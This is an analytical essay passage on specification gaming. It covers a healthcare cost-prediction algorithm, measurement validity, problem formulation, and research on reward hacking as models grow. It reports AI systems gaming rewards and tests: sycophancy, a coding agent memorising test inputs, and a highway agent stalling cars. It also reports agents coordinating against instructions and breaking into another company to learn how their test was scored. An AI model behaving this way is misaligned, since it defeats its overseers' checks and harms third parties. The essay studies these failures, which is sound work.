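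If they are right, the conflict is between private and public interests, and the system did what its owners wanted. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) defines a system as aligned if it tries to behave as the people deploying it intend. A cost predictor would count as aligned if the insurer deploying it wanted to predict costs. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) instead calls an objective misspecified when the resulting behaviour doesn't meet the user's expectations. A doctor who expected the score to identify sick patients could then call its objective misspecified, even if the score did what the insurer expected.

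In an example from Pan and colleagues, health is the proxy and cost is the target, the reverse of the healthcare case. A simulated agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its objective is to reduce the risk to the patient's health. The researchers judge the treatment from the perspective of a poorer patient who wants the cheapest option. Larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers assumed that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so the extra insulin saves money only if preventing one visit takes fewer than about 4,200 units. The larger models' treatment cost more overall, so the researchers counted it as misaligned, though a patient who could afford the insulin might be very happy with it.

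However, the private-interest account gives the design of the healthcare algorithm too much credit. Even for a health system concerned only with money, avoidable cost might have been a better label than total cost, and hospitals were using the score to find people with complex health needs. Total cost was therefore a questionable choice for the algorithm's users as well as for patients, so it is at least as plausible that the choice was a mistake as that it was a deliberate trade-off.

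The account fits Facebook's 2020 decision much better, because the company knew what it was giving up. With sycophancy, a conflict of interest is possible but less visible. People rate flattering replies highly and say they would return, which could benefit a company even when the advice is bad for its users.

An audit gives an organisation a reason to change its objective if it shows that the objective misstates the organisation's goal. But an organisation that is already getting what it wants has no such reason, and may not use a better label until regulators, customers or the threat of lawsuits change its incentives.

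### A failure of measurement

Fairness researchers have described the healthcare case without mentioning gaming. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) treat it as a failed attempt to measure a construct, their term for something that cannot be observed directly. Their other examples include socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness. Measuring a construct requires assumptions that connect it to data, such as that cost is a reasonable measure of need.

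Jacobs and Wallach propose checking such measures for reliability and validity, as social scientists do. A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching probably didn't improve that much in a year, so the measure seems unreliable.

A measure is valid if it captures the right thing, and several of their checks show the problem with cost. One is what else the measure reflects, and cost reflects access to care as well as illness. Another is whether the measure is related to other characteristics as expected. Given the large racial differences in health in the United States, the share of Black patients among those selected, only 18 percent, was suspiciously low. A third is whether the measure predicts related facts that were not used to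 construct it, and patients with equal predicted costs did not have equal health.

The remedy is to write down these assumptions and test them before anyone uses the scores. Agreement between two measures is not enough to confirm them, because two risk scores that both rely on arrests will tend to agree even if neither tracks crime.

This description also covers systems that do not optimise anything. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured earnings over a rolling one-month period, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The mistake resembles the healthcare one, although no algorithm learned it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same approach to a newer kind of system, language models that judge other models' answers.

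I find this a better description of the healthcare algorithm than specification gaming, because it places the fault in an assumption that people could have tested beforehand. The description is less complete for feeds, where a measure can pass every test before deployment and still fail once publishers learn how to raise it.

### A choice about what problem to solve

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, question whether there is always a settled intention for a system to violate. They draw on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One of the team's projects was for CarCorp, which passed details of people seeking car loans, many with poor credit, to dealers who might finance them. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of these leads.

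The team first defined a good lead as one that a dealer would finance, and tried to match each person with a suitable dealer. It had too little data on dealers' decisions, so it switched to predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500. Matching gave most applicants some chance of reaching a dealer, while the cutoff would exclude people below 500 even if dealers had financed similar people before. But matching was not plainly fairer, because it could reproduce any prejudice in the dealers' past choices.

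The team did not explicitly debate these ethical consequences. The available data, the cost of buying more and the difficulty of the prediction task had more influence on the goal. The company halted the project when nobody could build an accurate model. Passi and Barocas conclude that the goal itself changed in practice as the team looked for a version it could predict. The project began with no fixed intention against which to judge the final objective.

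They propose intervening while people are still deciding what to predict, because tests of the finished model don't examine that choice. Even a small change in what is predicted can affect who is selected. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), which also discusses the healthcare study as a case of problem formulation, gives an example from tax audits. Predicting how much tax someone has misreported selects very different people than predicting whether the amount exceeds a threshold.

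*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) recommends that policymakers and the groups most vulnerable to unfair outcomes help build an explicit causal model of the problem, including delayed effects and feedback loops. People who struggle to reach a clinic might well have pointed out that low spending doesn't mean good health. But consultation only helps if it can change the decision. Amsterdam consulted a council that included welfare recipients, and piloted its fraud model despite their opposition.

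### What the cases imply for more capable systems

Hadshar cites two tentative signs that specification gaming may get worse as AI improves. The first is a 2022 finding that larger language models, and those with more preference training, gave more sycophantic answers, though she adds that this is evidence only if specification gaming caused the sycophancy. The second is Pan and colleagues' study, which varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand.

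One of their agents controlled some of the cars joining a simulated highway. The goal was mainly to keep the average commute short, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all the cars. With a smaller neural network, the agent learned to merge its cars with little disruption. With a larger one, it stopped its cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations.

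In four of the five cases where performance on the target fell, it fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size, so tests on smaller networks gave little warning. The proxy and the target were also positively correlated in most environments, so a positive correlation offers little protection. However, in an aeroplane game where the agent earned its reward by surviving without shooting, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the target.

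These were small agents in simulations, and tests on language models have since given mixed results. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited its evaluator 8 percent of the time after training, while models with 7 to 8 billion did so 45 to 50 percent of the time. This increase resembles the sudden shifts in the earlier study, although all of these models are small by current standards.

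Other results suggest the opposite. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, more capable ones cheated less on programming problems, though GPT-5 and o4-mini had higher rates on ambiguous problems. In *SpecBench*, every leading coding agent passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models did better on the hidden ones.

However, *SpecBench* counts any gap between visible and hidden tests as reward hacking. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is plainly a hack. Other programs failed because their parts didn't work together, which could just be poor programming. Weaker models may therefore have larger gaps because they are less competent. Krakovna saw the same ambiguity in language models' falsehoods.

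Harder tasks seem to make the problem worse. In *SpecBench*, the largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text-based games and found that most hacked more often as the games got harder. So a better model might cheat less on any given task but still cheat as often in practice, because people give it harder work.

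Larger reward models aren't reliably harder to fool, either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of good answers and answers designed to fool them. The models preferred the good answer 68 to 84 percent of the time on average, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones.

Uuk and colleagues note that their "weakly plausible" rating for reward hacking reflects systems a generation old, so it does not rule out anything newer systems might do. A more informative incident for newer systems occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines how they did so in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

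The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and around 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI apparently hadn't implemented such a check.

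METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable, so their account of the motive is provisional. One incident also can't show how often agents behave this way. Even so, the incident clearly fits the narrow definition, because the agents were looking for ways to get a passing score without doing the task.

A static predictor is weak evidence about systems like these. The healthcare algorithm had no actions to choose from and no information about how anyone would evaluate it. Making it more accurate would not have widened the gap between cost and illness. A more capable agent, however, can depart further from what its designers intended even if its objective stays the same.

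Chatbots and feeds fall between these extremes because training or ranking selects among many possible outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a flawed reward as

reward = α × true acceptability + (1 − α) × a spurious feature

Suppose α is 0.6 and the spurious feature is flattery. A candid answer with an acceptability of 0.8 and a flattery score of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.52. A flattering answer with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 gets 0.66, so training favours the worse answer. A feed can also change its users. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses a simple simulation in which recommendations alter a user's preferences to show that pursuing the proxy can then do harm that ordinary tests before deployment would miss.

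The healthcare case is more useful as evidence about the people who check AI systems. Hadshar reasons that a wrong objective could do large-scale harm only if it were subtle enough that people would deploy the system in high-stakes settings. Cost prediction met that condition for years, partly because the industry judged its algorithms by how well they predicted cost. OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2025, when it relied on users' approval to test a model it had partly trained on the same signal.
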